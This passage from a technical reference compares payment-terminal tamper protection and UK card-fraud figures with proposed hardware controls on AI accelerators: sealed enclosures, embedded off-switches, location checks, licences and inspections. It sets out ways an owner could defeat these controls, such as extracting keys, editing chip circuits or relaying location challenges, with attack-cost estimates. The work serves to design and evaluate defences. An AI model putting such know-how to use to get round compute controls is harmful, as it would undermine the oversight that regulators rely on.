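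Murdoch and Anderson also proposed a technical remedy, in which the card would keep its own log, protected by keys used for nothing else. Experts would read the log only in a dispute. Breaking the payment system would not automatically compromise the evidence in the log.

### How an approval ends

A terminal's approval normally expires six years after a newer version of the requirements takes effect. If a ticket machine contains a keypad or card reader with its own approval, the whole machine's approval ends when the first of these approvals expires. The Council has postponed the expiry date for every version since the third, as its guide and bulletins and NCR Voyix's *Payment Hardware End of Support* (2025) show.

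| Version | Closed to new approvals | Original expiry | Later expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2008 | April 2014 | |
| 2 | April 2011 | April 2017 | |
| 3 | April 2014 | April 2020 | April 2021 |
| 4 | September 2017 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| 5 | June 2021 | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| 6 | June 2026 | April 2030 | April 2032 |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) lists reasons for the latest postponement, including a shortage of technicians, limited hardware supply and complicated upgrades, particularly for unattended machines. The Council acknowledged that older terminals may resist some new attacks less well, but did not expect one more year to increase the risk materially. That may be right for a single year, but merchants who have seen four postponements in a row have less reason to replace their terminals early.

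A terminal can keep working after its approval expires. Each card network decides whether merchants may still buy or use an expired model, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?*. Merchants who keep one may face more paperwork. VikingCloud's *PTS POI v3 Device Expiration* advised those with version 3 terminals to use a different self-assessment form unless their bank had exempted them. Some expired terminals can stay in Council-validated encryption services if the provider still supports them, according to Tevora's *PCI Compliance for Legacy Devices*.

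New Zealand retires terminals sooner than other markets. Grant Thornton considers the stricter dates necessary because merchants there would otherwise keep old models, whereas in Australia the banks influence which terminals shops get, so old models continue to be replaced.

Firmware approvals end sooner because version 6 requires re-examination every three years, and they can't outlast the terminal's approval. Before version 5, a manufacturer could get approval for a terminal whose firmware nobody could update, so a flaw discovered later might remain for the life of the device. Grant Thornton sees the three-year limit as a way to keep outdated code from staying in use.

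The PCI Security Standards Council's *PIN Transaction Security Devices With Expired Approvals* explains that the date beside a firmware version turns orange at the end of its expiry year, and red once the re-evaluation period has passed. Manufacturers can still submit maintenance fixes for a terminal whose approval has expired, unless they have declared the model end-of-life.

A serious break can end an approval early. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's 2020 guide, a manufacturer must report a breach or compromise within 24 hours of discovering it, first by telephone and then by email. It must state how many products are affected and where they are, and give details of any compromised keys. The Council then alerts the card networks, tries to obtain one of the compromised terminals, works with the manufacturer and the police, and prepares advice for the manufacturer's customers.

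If the terminal clearly no longer protects against current threats, the Council can withdraw its approval after notifying the manufacturer in writing. The guide names no model that has lost its approval this way. Public accounts of the Ingenico, Verifone and PAX flaws describe patches, and APACS left the terminals from the 2008 study in use. A patch is often the better remedy, because withdrawing an approval only changes a list on a website and doesn't affect terminals already in shops. The networks would decide whether to remove those terminals, and merchants would have to pay for new ones.

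EMVCo's checks before it extends a certificate can keep an outdated chip out of new cards, but cards already issued stay in use until they expire or banks replace them.

### Fraud before and after chip cards

Chip and PIN became operational in Britain on 1 January 2005 and compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. The figures below are in millions of pounds, cover fraud on British cards and are not adjusted for inflation. The 2004 and 2008 figures come from Electronic Payments International, except the totals, which come from Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* and PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*. The 2010 figures also come from PYMNTS, and the 2016 and 2025 figures come from UK Finance.

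| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 | 504 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 | 610 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 | 365.4 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 | 618.1 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 594.9 |

Counterfeit fraud has fallen by 97% since 2008 and now makes up less than 1% of the total. Remote purchases, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, make up 71%.

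The decline in counterfeiting began years after chip and PIN arrived. Counterfeit losses dipped in 2005, then rose by 75% in three years, because criminals could still copy the magnetic strip and use it in countries without chip terminals. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years. Chip and PIN had also made tampering with shop terminals more rewarding, because customers now typed in the same PIN that they used at cash machines. Electronic Payments International reports that losses inside British shops, by contrast, fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009.

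Fraud has fallen as a share of spending on British cards, from 0.14% in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer, and to 0.057% in 2025, according to UK Finance. The average loss per case also fell, from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, but the number of cases roughly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 3.8 million.

Evidence from elsewhere is less detailed but broadly similar. In the United States, Romeo reports in *Payment Card Security and the Arrival of EMV* that counterfeit losses fell relative to other kinds of fraud after the liability shift. In the European Economic Area, payment fraud of all kinds rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), but this was only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion and credit transfers for €2.5 billion,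 according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). More than half of credit transfer fraud, by value, involved criminals manipulating the payer.

### How much did tamper response contribute?

We can't answer that question from these totals. UK Finance defines counterfeit fraud as the use of fake cards made with data from the magnetic strip. It fell as shops and cash machines around the world stopped relying on the strip, a change that would have happened even if terminals had no tamper sensors.

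Tamper detection also cannot explain most of the fall in British counterfeit losses, because terminals already had it while losses were rising to their 2008 peak and still had it when losses halved the following year. At about the same time, banks were improving their monitoring, more foreign shops were accepting chips, and newer cards no longer had to contain a usable copy of the strip data. All of these changes would have reduced counterfeiting.

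Some fraud moved online, but the figures don't show how much. Between 2004 and 2008, annual losses from remote purchases grew by £178 million, while those from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards together fell by only £20 million. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so remote fraud would probably have risen even without chip cards.

The effects of newer defences are just as hard to separate. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require a second proof of identity. The extra check probably explains part of the difference, but purchases from distant sellers may be riskier anyway.

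The categories also describe how a criminal used a card, not where he got its details. If a gang records card numbers from a bugged terminal and uses them to buy things online, the loss counts as remote purchase fraud. Some of the damage from weak terminals may therefore appear in the figures for remote purchases, which don't involve a terminal.

A better test would compare terminal models in the same country and year by dividing the number of frauds investigators traced to each model by the number of terminals of that model in use. The banks and card networks have much of the data, since they already look for shops that defrauded customers have in common. UK Finance's published figures don't break losses down by terminal model.

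## How does an AI accelerator held by an untrusted owner differ from a payment terminal?

Erasing the keys in a payment terminal makes it worthless to a thief who wanted them, but an AI accelerator can still do arithmetic after its keys are erased, and that may be all its owner wants from it. The owner may also hold the accelerator lawfully in his own building, and no customer will notice missing money if he removes a control.

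### What the hardware would guard

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe several controls that accelerators could carry:

- A location report is a signed message that shows roughly where the accelerator is.
- A training record lets a developer prove something about a model, for example that training it took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing how the developer built it.
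- A usage limit blocks some kinds of work, such as a training run above a set size.
- A licence lets the accelerator work only until the licence runs out.

Location reports and training records depend on a private key inside the hardware, much as a bank card's signature does. If a tampered accelerator erases that key, it can't sign false reports, so the payment terminal's defence of erasing keys works fairly well here. It works poorly for usage limits and licences, because an owner who wants to escape those needs only a chip that runs. Erasing keys stops the owner only if the chip can't run without them, or if the tamper response also destroys part of the chip.

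Even a location report can be trusted only if the accelerator's key is still secret. A server at a known place can check the location by sending the accelerator a challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so he gains nothing by relaying the challenge to a distant chip, a trick that still works on many contactless cards. But the timing only shows where the key is, so an owner who extracted it could leave it in a cheap computer at the approved site and ship the accelerator abroad.

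### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

The best-developed proposal for all of these controls is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a small extra computer, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, reads the data and instructions that pass through, and signs statements about them. Guarantee processors can also pool their records to produce one statement about how much computing a model took across thousands of accelerators.

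When sensors detect a breach of the enclosure, the flexHEG wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. Petrie and colleagues keep the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger erasure remotely. The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrives.

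Wiping the keys still leaves a working accelerator, so the design has an optional extra step that permanently disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list three ways to do this. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical circuits. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could leave the chip unable to function. A more experimental option is to use a small electrical pulse to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne consider capacitors a good option for existing designs because they need no change to the main chip. Antifuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

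A less violent method ties the accelerator's firmware to its enclosure. The hardware calculates a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh, so cutting the mesh destroys the key, even if the accelerator has no battery. If that key decrypts the firmware, a tampered accelerator can't start. But measuring the mesh may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The accelerators would also share the same secret firmware, so an owner who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every accelerator he had opened (a class break).

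The guarantee processor also needs protection from its own makers, because states that don't trust each other would all have to rely on it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another suggestion is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result. Payment certification has no close equivalent, since most of the banks, shops and cardholders who rely on a certificate never see the evidence behind it.

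Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that building all this into the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for accelerators without the controls to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

A retrofitted version, such as a replacement for the card that connects an accelerator to the data-centre network, could be ready sooner but would be easier to separate from the accelerator. New firmware would be quicker still but would rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

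### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a licensing design that needs no enclosure. It puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the accelerator's silicon. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as routing data left or right, and stops when its authorisation runs out.

A block gets its authorisation in four steps:

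1. It generates a random number and sends it out of the chip.
2. The authority that controls the chip signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone switches the chip on. Petrie chose this arrangement because a chip that needs regular permission stops when its permission runs out, without an "off" signal, which nobody can reliably send to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Each licence answers a fresh random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

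One block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 accelerator. To unlock a chip physically, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Most common ion-beam machines also can't resolve circuits as fine as those on the newest chips. Tarnovsky needed six or seven hours per chip when he attacked a much simpler product, so making thousands of edits on every accelerator would be very difficult.

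In the main version of the design, the accelerator holds no secret, because a public key is enough to check a licence. It therefore has nothing to erase and needs no battery or sensor. The design relies on tamper resistance, as a bank-card chip does, and it would fail the Council's requirement A1 for terminals because it does not detect tampering.

Redundancy helps much less against a design mistake. Ten thousand identical blocks all contain the same flaw, so an attacker who finds an electrical disturbance or an input that fools one may be able to fool the rest. Petrie proposes mixing several independently designed blocks on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. Each non-cryptographic block would store 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to reproduce 50 bits chosen at random by the block. Five years of licences would reveal at most about half the secret,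 so an attacker would still have to guess around 25 bits. That would take about 34 million guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second.

The private key that signs licences is the most valuable target, because anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts its signatures without touching any hardware. Petrie would divide control of the key among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips. The base keys from which banks calculate terminals' keys are a similar weak point in the payment industry, which too keeps them in guarded hardware far from the devices.

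### Deployment and law in December 2026

Neither design is close to a finished product. The off-switch is still a proposal, and the flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention only takes detailed measurements of power use.

Accelerator makers have made the most progress with software. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes that will require neoclouds outside the United States, which rent out AI accelerators, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators and estimates their location from server data and communication delays.

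Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring warehouses.

The requirement works somewhat like the card networks' rules, because it binds customers who want to keep doing business with the company, but it binds a smuggler much less. A report from software on a server that the owner controls is also weaker evidence than one from sealed hardware. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed Nvidia's confidential computing in April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that the feature, which encrypts data during processing and signs a record of the software in use, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.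 Researchers have since published physical attacks that undermine attestation, in which a server processor signs a statement identifying the software it runs.

The United States may soon require location checks by law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips are tracked or their inventories checked. The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). As of 5 December, the act is not law, and its wording could still change.

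The Chip Security Act may not require any tamper-resistant hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. That version requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic audits at the customer's site also qualify, so Commerce could comply by using inspectors and a list of serial numbers.

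The industry disagrees about how hard tracking would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. Reporting a location is also much easier than withstanding an owner who attacks the reporting mechanism, so Foster's account provides little evidence about tamper response.

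### Terminal and accelerator side by side

The figures for accelerators' heat, data links and service life come from Petrie and Aarne, and the prices are rough.

| | Payment terminal | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About £50 for a basic reader | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Heat | Too little to need a fan | Up to 1,200 watts per chip |
| Data links through the enclosure | Card contacts and an ordinary network connection | On an H100, 900 gigabytes a second to nearby accelerators and 128 towards the wider network |
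| Repair | The shop returns it and gets another | Data-centre staff replace failed parts on site |
| Service life | Often up to ten years | About three to four years for the most advanced work, longer for other work |
| Units per site | A few in most shops | Thousands or more in a large data centre |
| Value of one broken unit | Card details and PINs until someone notices | One accelerator's computing power, free of controls |
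| Who holds it | A merchant who normally wants it to stay secure | An owner who may want the controls gone |
| Who would notice a break | Customers and banks, when money goes missing | Possibly nobody, unless reports stop or an inspector looks |

Some of these differences help the defender. An accelerator's higher price, for example, leaves far more money for protection. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would accept extra costs of 1–2% in typical circumstances ($300 to $600 on a $30,000 accelerator), 5% ($1,500) if regulations required the protection, and 20% ($6,000) with strong high-level support. Even $300 would buy several basic card readers, each with its own switch, mesh and secure processor.

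An accelerator's shorter service life also helps, because manufacturers could redesign the enclosure with every generation, while a terminal keeps its original mesh. But old accelerators still work after better ones replace them, so anyone who wants the controls on those accelerators to cover smaller AI systems has to assume that the controls will face attack for much longer than four years.

One unlocked accelerator is worth little to someone who needs thousands to train a leading model. The security goal for Petrie's off-switch therefore concerns unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The cost of repeating an attack matters even more here than it does for terminals, since a single bugged terminal can record thousands of cards.

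The exception is an accelerator whose secrets give access to other accelerators. In one protocol that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each accelerator encrypts its data with one session key, which it shares with every accelerator it sends data to. An attacker who breaks one accelerator could read or forge the messages of all those that send to it. Having each sender occasionally sign with its private key would limit the forgery but not the eavesdropping.

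### Heat, cables and failed parts

A payment terminal gives off so little heat that its maker can seal it completely. A single accelerator chip may give off as much heat as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to cross the protected boundary.

Petrie and Aarne describe two places for that boundary. It could run between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, but the mesh would then have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Or it could enclose the cooling plate too, which would require a way to carry heat out through the wall. Air cooling needs openings, and an attacker could insert tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest blocking the line of sight with metal-coated foam and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop outside. The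 closed loop leaves fewer openings, but anything that failed inside it would be out of reach.

Heat may also cause false alarms. Terminals treat extreme temperatures as a sign of attack, and Petrie and Aarne would add a sensor for how quickly the temperature changes. An accelerator warms and cools sharply as its workload starts and stops, so the designer would have to set wide limits, and an attack that stayed within them might go undetected.

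Data links create another opening. A single purchase produces about a kilobyte of traffic between card and terminal, while an H100's connection to its neighbours can carry as much in one second as about 900 million purchases. These wires have to leave the enclosure, and Drimer and colleagues showed in 2008 what can happen when a wire carrying valuable data runs outside the protected area. The defence is to encrypt everything that crosses the boundary. By Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate, this would take computing effort equal to the following shares of an H100's capacity:

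| Traffic | Speed, gigabytes a second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the wider network | 128 | About 0.5% |
| To nearby accelerators | 900 | About 3% |
| To the accelerator's own memory | 3,000 | About 11% |

Memory therefore belongs inside the enclosure, where its traffic doesn't need encryption. Dedicated circuits could reduce the overhead of encrypting the remaining traffic, though Petrie and Aarne note that such circuits don't usually handle this much data.

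A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, avoids much of this work because the fastest links stay inside and the designer doesn't have to fit a mesh around each model of chip. But every part inside becomes hard to repair. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 accelerators. If each had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 97%. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spares so that a rack can lose a few accelerators and keep running. They expect this to be easier in the NVL72, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid-like clusters, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

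False alarms also get more expensive as the enclosure gets larger. If a faulty sensor permanently disabled a rack of 72 accelerators at $30,000 each, the loss would be about $2.2 million, or more if the surrounding equipment was disabled too. An attacker also gains more from defeating a rack-sized enclosure, because it gives him access to all 72 accelerators at once.

The off-switch avoids the cooling and cabling problems because its defences are part of the chip. That is a strong reason to put at least some protection in the silicon, but only the accelerator's designer can do it.

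### An owner who wants the controls gone

The payment industry already deals with hostile holders. The Council's rule on PINs leaking through sound or radio emissions assumes that a sales clerk is helping the attacker. Cardholders can take home cards that contain their banks' keys, so the smartcard table gives no points for difficulty of access. Pay-TV customers are an even closer match for an untrusted accelerator owner, because they stood to gain from a cracked card.

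The larger difference is what happens after a successful attack. A thief with a stolen PIN still needs a bank to pay out, and the bank can limit withdrawals, spot unusual activity or cancel the card. An accelerator whose controls have been disabled can run without anyone's approval. The vendor can still refuse to supply updates, spare parts or new chips, but that matters much less to a smuggler who never had a contract than to a company that wants the next generation.

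The scoring system only slightly reflects whether the attacker owns the device. The hypothetical attack on a terminal's keypad scored 25 points on ENISA's security-box table, 13 for identification and 12 for exploitation. One of the exploitation points came from the risk of handling the terminal in a shop for up to an hour. An owner doesn't face that risk, so exploitation falls to 11 and the total to 24. This lowers the same hardware's rating by one band, from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic.

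Other attacks would lose more points. If a thief needed risky access for a week or longer, that difficulty would add 5 exploitation points, and the attack would lose all 5 if the attacker owned the device. An attack that the table rules out because no thief could get usable access might also become possible for an owner.

Ownership should arguably reduce the points for samples too. The security-box table multiplies those points by five when an attack needs more than ten units, so an attack developed on eleven working units gets 10 points for samples alone. At $30,000 each, eleven accelerators would cost an outsider about $330,000, while someone who already owns 10,000 would use about 0.1% of them.

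### Where the scores stop rising

On the security-box table, any amount of work beyond 180 hours scores 5 points in identification. Two engineers pass that threshold in under three weeks. If a state put 200 people on the same problem for five years, at 1,800 hours each per year, it would score the same 5 points for 1.8 million hours of work, ten thousand times the threshold.

Equipment has a similar ceiling. In the smartcard table, any single tool above €200,000 normally counts as bespoke, so a €250,000 machine and a €25 million machine both score 5 points in identification. An attack that needs several different bespoke tools scores 7, the maximum. The top expertise level is specialists in more than one field, however many the attacker hires. The table does add a point for identification work that lasts more than four months, but a determined company could still do that.

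A buyer therefore can't tell from a rating of High whether a product would stop a capable company but not a state, or would stop both. This limitation is acceptable for payment cards, since few criminals would devote five years and a large laboratory to attacking them, but it is serious for accelerators. Petrie designs mainly against a secret, privately funded project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. Both opponents could reach the top category for time, expertise and equipment in these tables.

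Adding points at the top of the scale would be easy, but a laboratory would struggle to justify awarding them. Three person-months of testing, about what a new card chip gets, can't reveal much about what hundreds of specialists would find in five years. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They also say it is difficult to estimate the cost to such an attacker of defeating each further device, the figure a regulator would most need.

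### Tamper response or tamper evidence?

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the flexHEG is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Their confidence has some basis. Hardened security modules have been on sale for decades, and in April 2025 four of them, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. An accelerator can also combine an enclosure with locks in the silicon, so an attacker who gets past the enclosure's mesh must still bypass thousands of circuits.

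The lack of a public break is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that an accelerator could be protected as well. The makers of these modules publish little about their defences, and the modules don't have to shed 1,200 watts or exchange data at an accelerator's speed. A state might also be able to break the modules without disclosing it.

The rival view is that inspectors should aim to detect tampering afterwards rather than prevent it. Petrie and Aarne themselves provide much of the argument for this. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what a data centre has done. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery and no means of destroying the chip, so engineers could build it sooner, and a false alarm would lead to an inspection without destroying an accelerator. Data centres usually have cameras already, and inspectors of nuclear materials have long experience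 with seals. Some older seals can be defeated, but an owner would find it hard to open and reseal a large share of their accelerators without leaving a trace.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone checks for it. Altered PIN pads stayed in American shops until fraudulent transactions revealed them, and an unlocked accelerator may produce no such clue. Rehman points out that the "periodic" audits in the committee's version of the Chip Security Act could be predictable, which would let an owner move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman wants visits at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

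As a compromise modeled on payment terminals, an accelerator could erase its signing key when someone opened it, without damaging itself, and otherwise send frequent signals that nothing is wrong. Petrie and Aarne propose investigating any unit that stops sending them. A false alarm would then require a visit and a new key, much as it does for a terminal. The owner could still run the opened accelerator but couldn't pass it off as intact, and an inspector would know which rack to check.

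For a data centre at a known address whose owner admits inspectors, this looks like the more realistic standard, and it could be ready years earlier because it needs less delicate engineering. It fails against an owner who doesn't mind being caught. A government that seizes a data centre can turn inspectors away and run the accelerators for as long as they last, and inspectors can only record a smuggler's accelerators as missing. Against such owners, the defence has to stop the chip from working. An expiring licence has an advantage over a destructive alarm because it takes effect even if nobody opens the enclosure.

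## What should an attack-cost requirement for AI accelerators demand?

A requirement for AI accelerators should above all ensure that each repetition of an attack costs more than the attacker gains from one unlocked unit. Payment certifiers can accept a lower attack cost because banks limit what a thief can take. Regulators would need other ways to limit an attacker's gains, such as expiring licences and random inspections.

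### When does an attack pay?

The following model is this reference's own simplification, not a method that certifiers use. An attacker spends F once to work out how to unlock an accelerator, which means removing its controls. After that, each unit costs c to unlock and brings a gain of v. Unlocking n units pays when

n(v − c) > F

Suppose F is $5 million, c is $2,000 and v is $10,000. The attacker then gains $8,000 per unit and breaks even at 625 units. Either doubling F or raising c to $6,000 moves the break-even point to 1,250 units. If c reaches $10,000, the attacker gains nothing per unit and can't recover the $5 million at any scale.

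Black-market prices suggest a much larger gain for the newest hardware. US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's B300 accelerators to China, but B300 servers reportedly sell there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). That implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. At the top price in China, the markup is at least $2.7 million, or about $340,000 for each of the eight accelerators a server normally holds.

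If every B300 had a lock that stopped it from working in China, a smuggler could spend up to $340,000 on unlocking one without losing money. This figure is an upper bound because it uses the highest asking price and leaves out the smuggler's other costs. At that gain, with F and c unchanged, the attack would break even at 15 accelerators, which fit in two servers. If the true gain were a quarter as large, it would break even at 61.

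An attacker could get enough chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s within a week of a new US rule on remote access to AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That may be true of Nvidia's total sales, but even a small market could supply an attack that becomes profitable after 15 units.

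An attacker's gain can also rise after a product has passed its tests. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China in June 2026, to as much as $82,000, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. Assuming eight accelerators per server, the price of each rose from about $3,400 to $10,250. If a locked A100 were worthless and unlocking it restored the full price, an attacker would have had to unlock about 600 units to break even, down from about 3,500. Stricter border checks can therefore make breaking the locks more profitable.

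### A minimum for each unit

Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and at 10,000 chips a one-off cost of $5 million comes to $500 per chip. To make the attack unprofitable when the gain is $340,000 per chip, a designer would have to raise the one-off cost F to about $3.4 billion or the per-chip cost c to $339,500. No laboratory could show in a few months that an attack would cost $3.4 billion to devise. A laboratory could measure c more convincingly by carrying out the attack on a second unit and recording the hours, equipment and ruined hardware.

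The minimum for exploitation therefore matters most. The certifier should state this minimum in money as well as points, based on current prices for unlocked hardware. Secrets must also differ between units, because a leaked shared key would reduce c to almost nothing.

A per-unit attack cost of $340,000 is far above the $600 to $700 of machine time that Tarnovsky's attack needed, but chip designers may be able to impose it. If an attacker had to spend an hour editing each of 5,000 separate circuits in an off-switch, machine time alone would cost $500,000 per chip at Anderson's rental price of $100 an hour.

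That figure assumes the attacker has no easier option than editing the off-switch's circuits, such as fooling them with a voltage glitch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that these small circuits have enough room for defences against glitches and side channels, judging by the space such defences take up in smartcards and payment terminals.

Designers can also make failed attempts expensive. If tampering permanently disables an accelerator and four attempts in five fail, an attacker ruins four units on average for each success, a loss of about $280,000 to $340,000 at US server prices. A scoring table for accelerators should count those losses at purchase price. Under ENISA's smartcard table, using up nine samples adds no points to an attack's score, but nine B300s would cost more than $600,000.

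The attacker might recover part of that loss. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage components from the dead boards of banned Nvidia products and modify them by hand. Such shops also suggest that skilled labour for board-level work is easy to find. A control on a separate component that a technician can swap would probably have a low c.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

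The model fails when the attacker wants the computing power itself. A government that wants AI for its military may not care about an accelerator's resale price. A project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking 10,000 accelerators could afford $100,000 for each, even if the resale gain were only $10,000. The restricted B300s in China Telecom's network suggest that some state-owned companies use such hardware, but they don't show how much a government would pay to unlock it.

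Ansari sets different goals for different attackers. For companies and well-funded private groups, evading the controls should cost more than complying with them, which is close to requiring that c exceed v. For states, tampering should leave evidence that an inspector can find. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise treat protection against attackers up to state level as an open problem.

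Whether a state could afford to edit thousands of chips one by one depends heavily on the chip. At Tarnovsky's six or seven hours each, 10,000 chips would occupy seven or eight ion-beam machines running day and night for a year, which a state could easily afford. Ansari's claim that such editing is economically implausible even for a state is more convincing for a chip with thousands of separate locks.

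### What could replace the bank?

A regulator could revoke an accelerator's key the way a bank cancels a card, but this would stop the accelerator only if it regularly needed something from outside, such as a new licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a licence only after auditors receive evidence that the owner followed the agreed rules.

Short licences reduce what an attacker gains by defeating other checks. Suppose an attacker has defeated the location check but not the licence check, and would earn $340,000 evenly over four years. If the regulator notices and refuses to renew a three-month licence, the attacker keeps at most a sixteenth of that, or about $21,000. An attacker who removes the licence check keeps the full $340,000, so that check needs the highest pass mark. When a licence runs out, the accelerator could slow down instead of stopping. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes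 would cut it to 1% of its normal performance, which would make it nearly as useless to a smuggler as one that had stopped.

The main objection to licences is that whoever issues them can shut down another country's data centres, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. According to GamersNexus, China's internet regulator has already demanded answers about possible US government backdoors in American chips. Several countries could share control of the licences, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Manufacturers might be easier to persuade. O'Gara and colleagues expect reliable controls to reduce the need for further export restrictions, which would keep more markets open to them.

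Approvals should expire too, but an expiry date has little effect if owners can carry on as before. For accelerators, expiry could end new sales of the model and automatically trigger shorter licences and more frequent inspections for units already in use. Owners could keep using their hardware, but under conditions that reflect its weaker protection.

### Inspection and liability

Inspectors don't need to check every accelerator. Suppose an owner has altered a share p of a large fleet, and an inspector who examines an altered unit notices the change with probability d. The chance that m random checks reveal at least one alteration is

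1 − (1 − pd)^m

If 1% of the fleet is altered and the inspector never misses an alteration, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of about 95%. If the inspector notices only half of the alterations, the probability falls to about 78%. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance depends on how much cheating the regulator wants to catch:

| Share of fleet altered | Checks if inspectors notice every alteration | Checks if they notice half |
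|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
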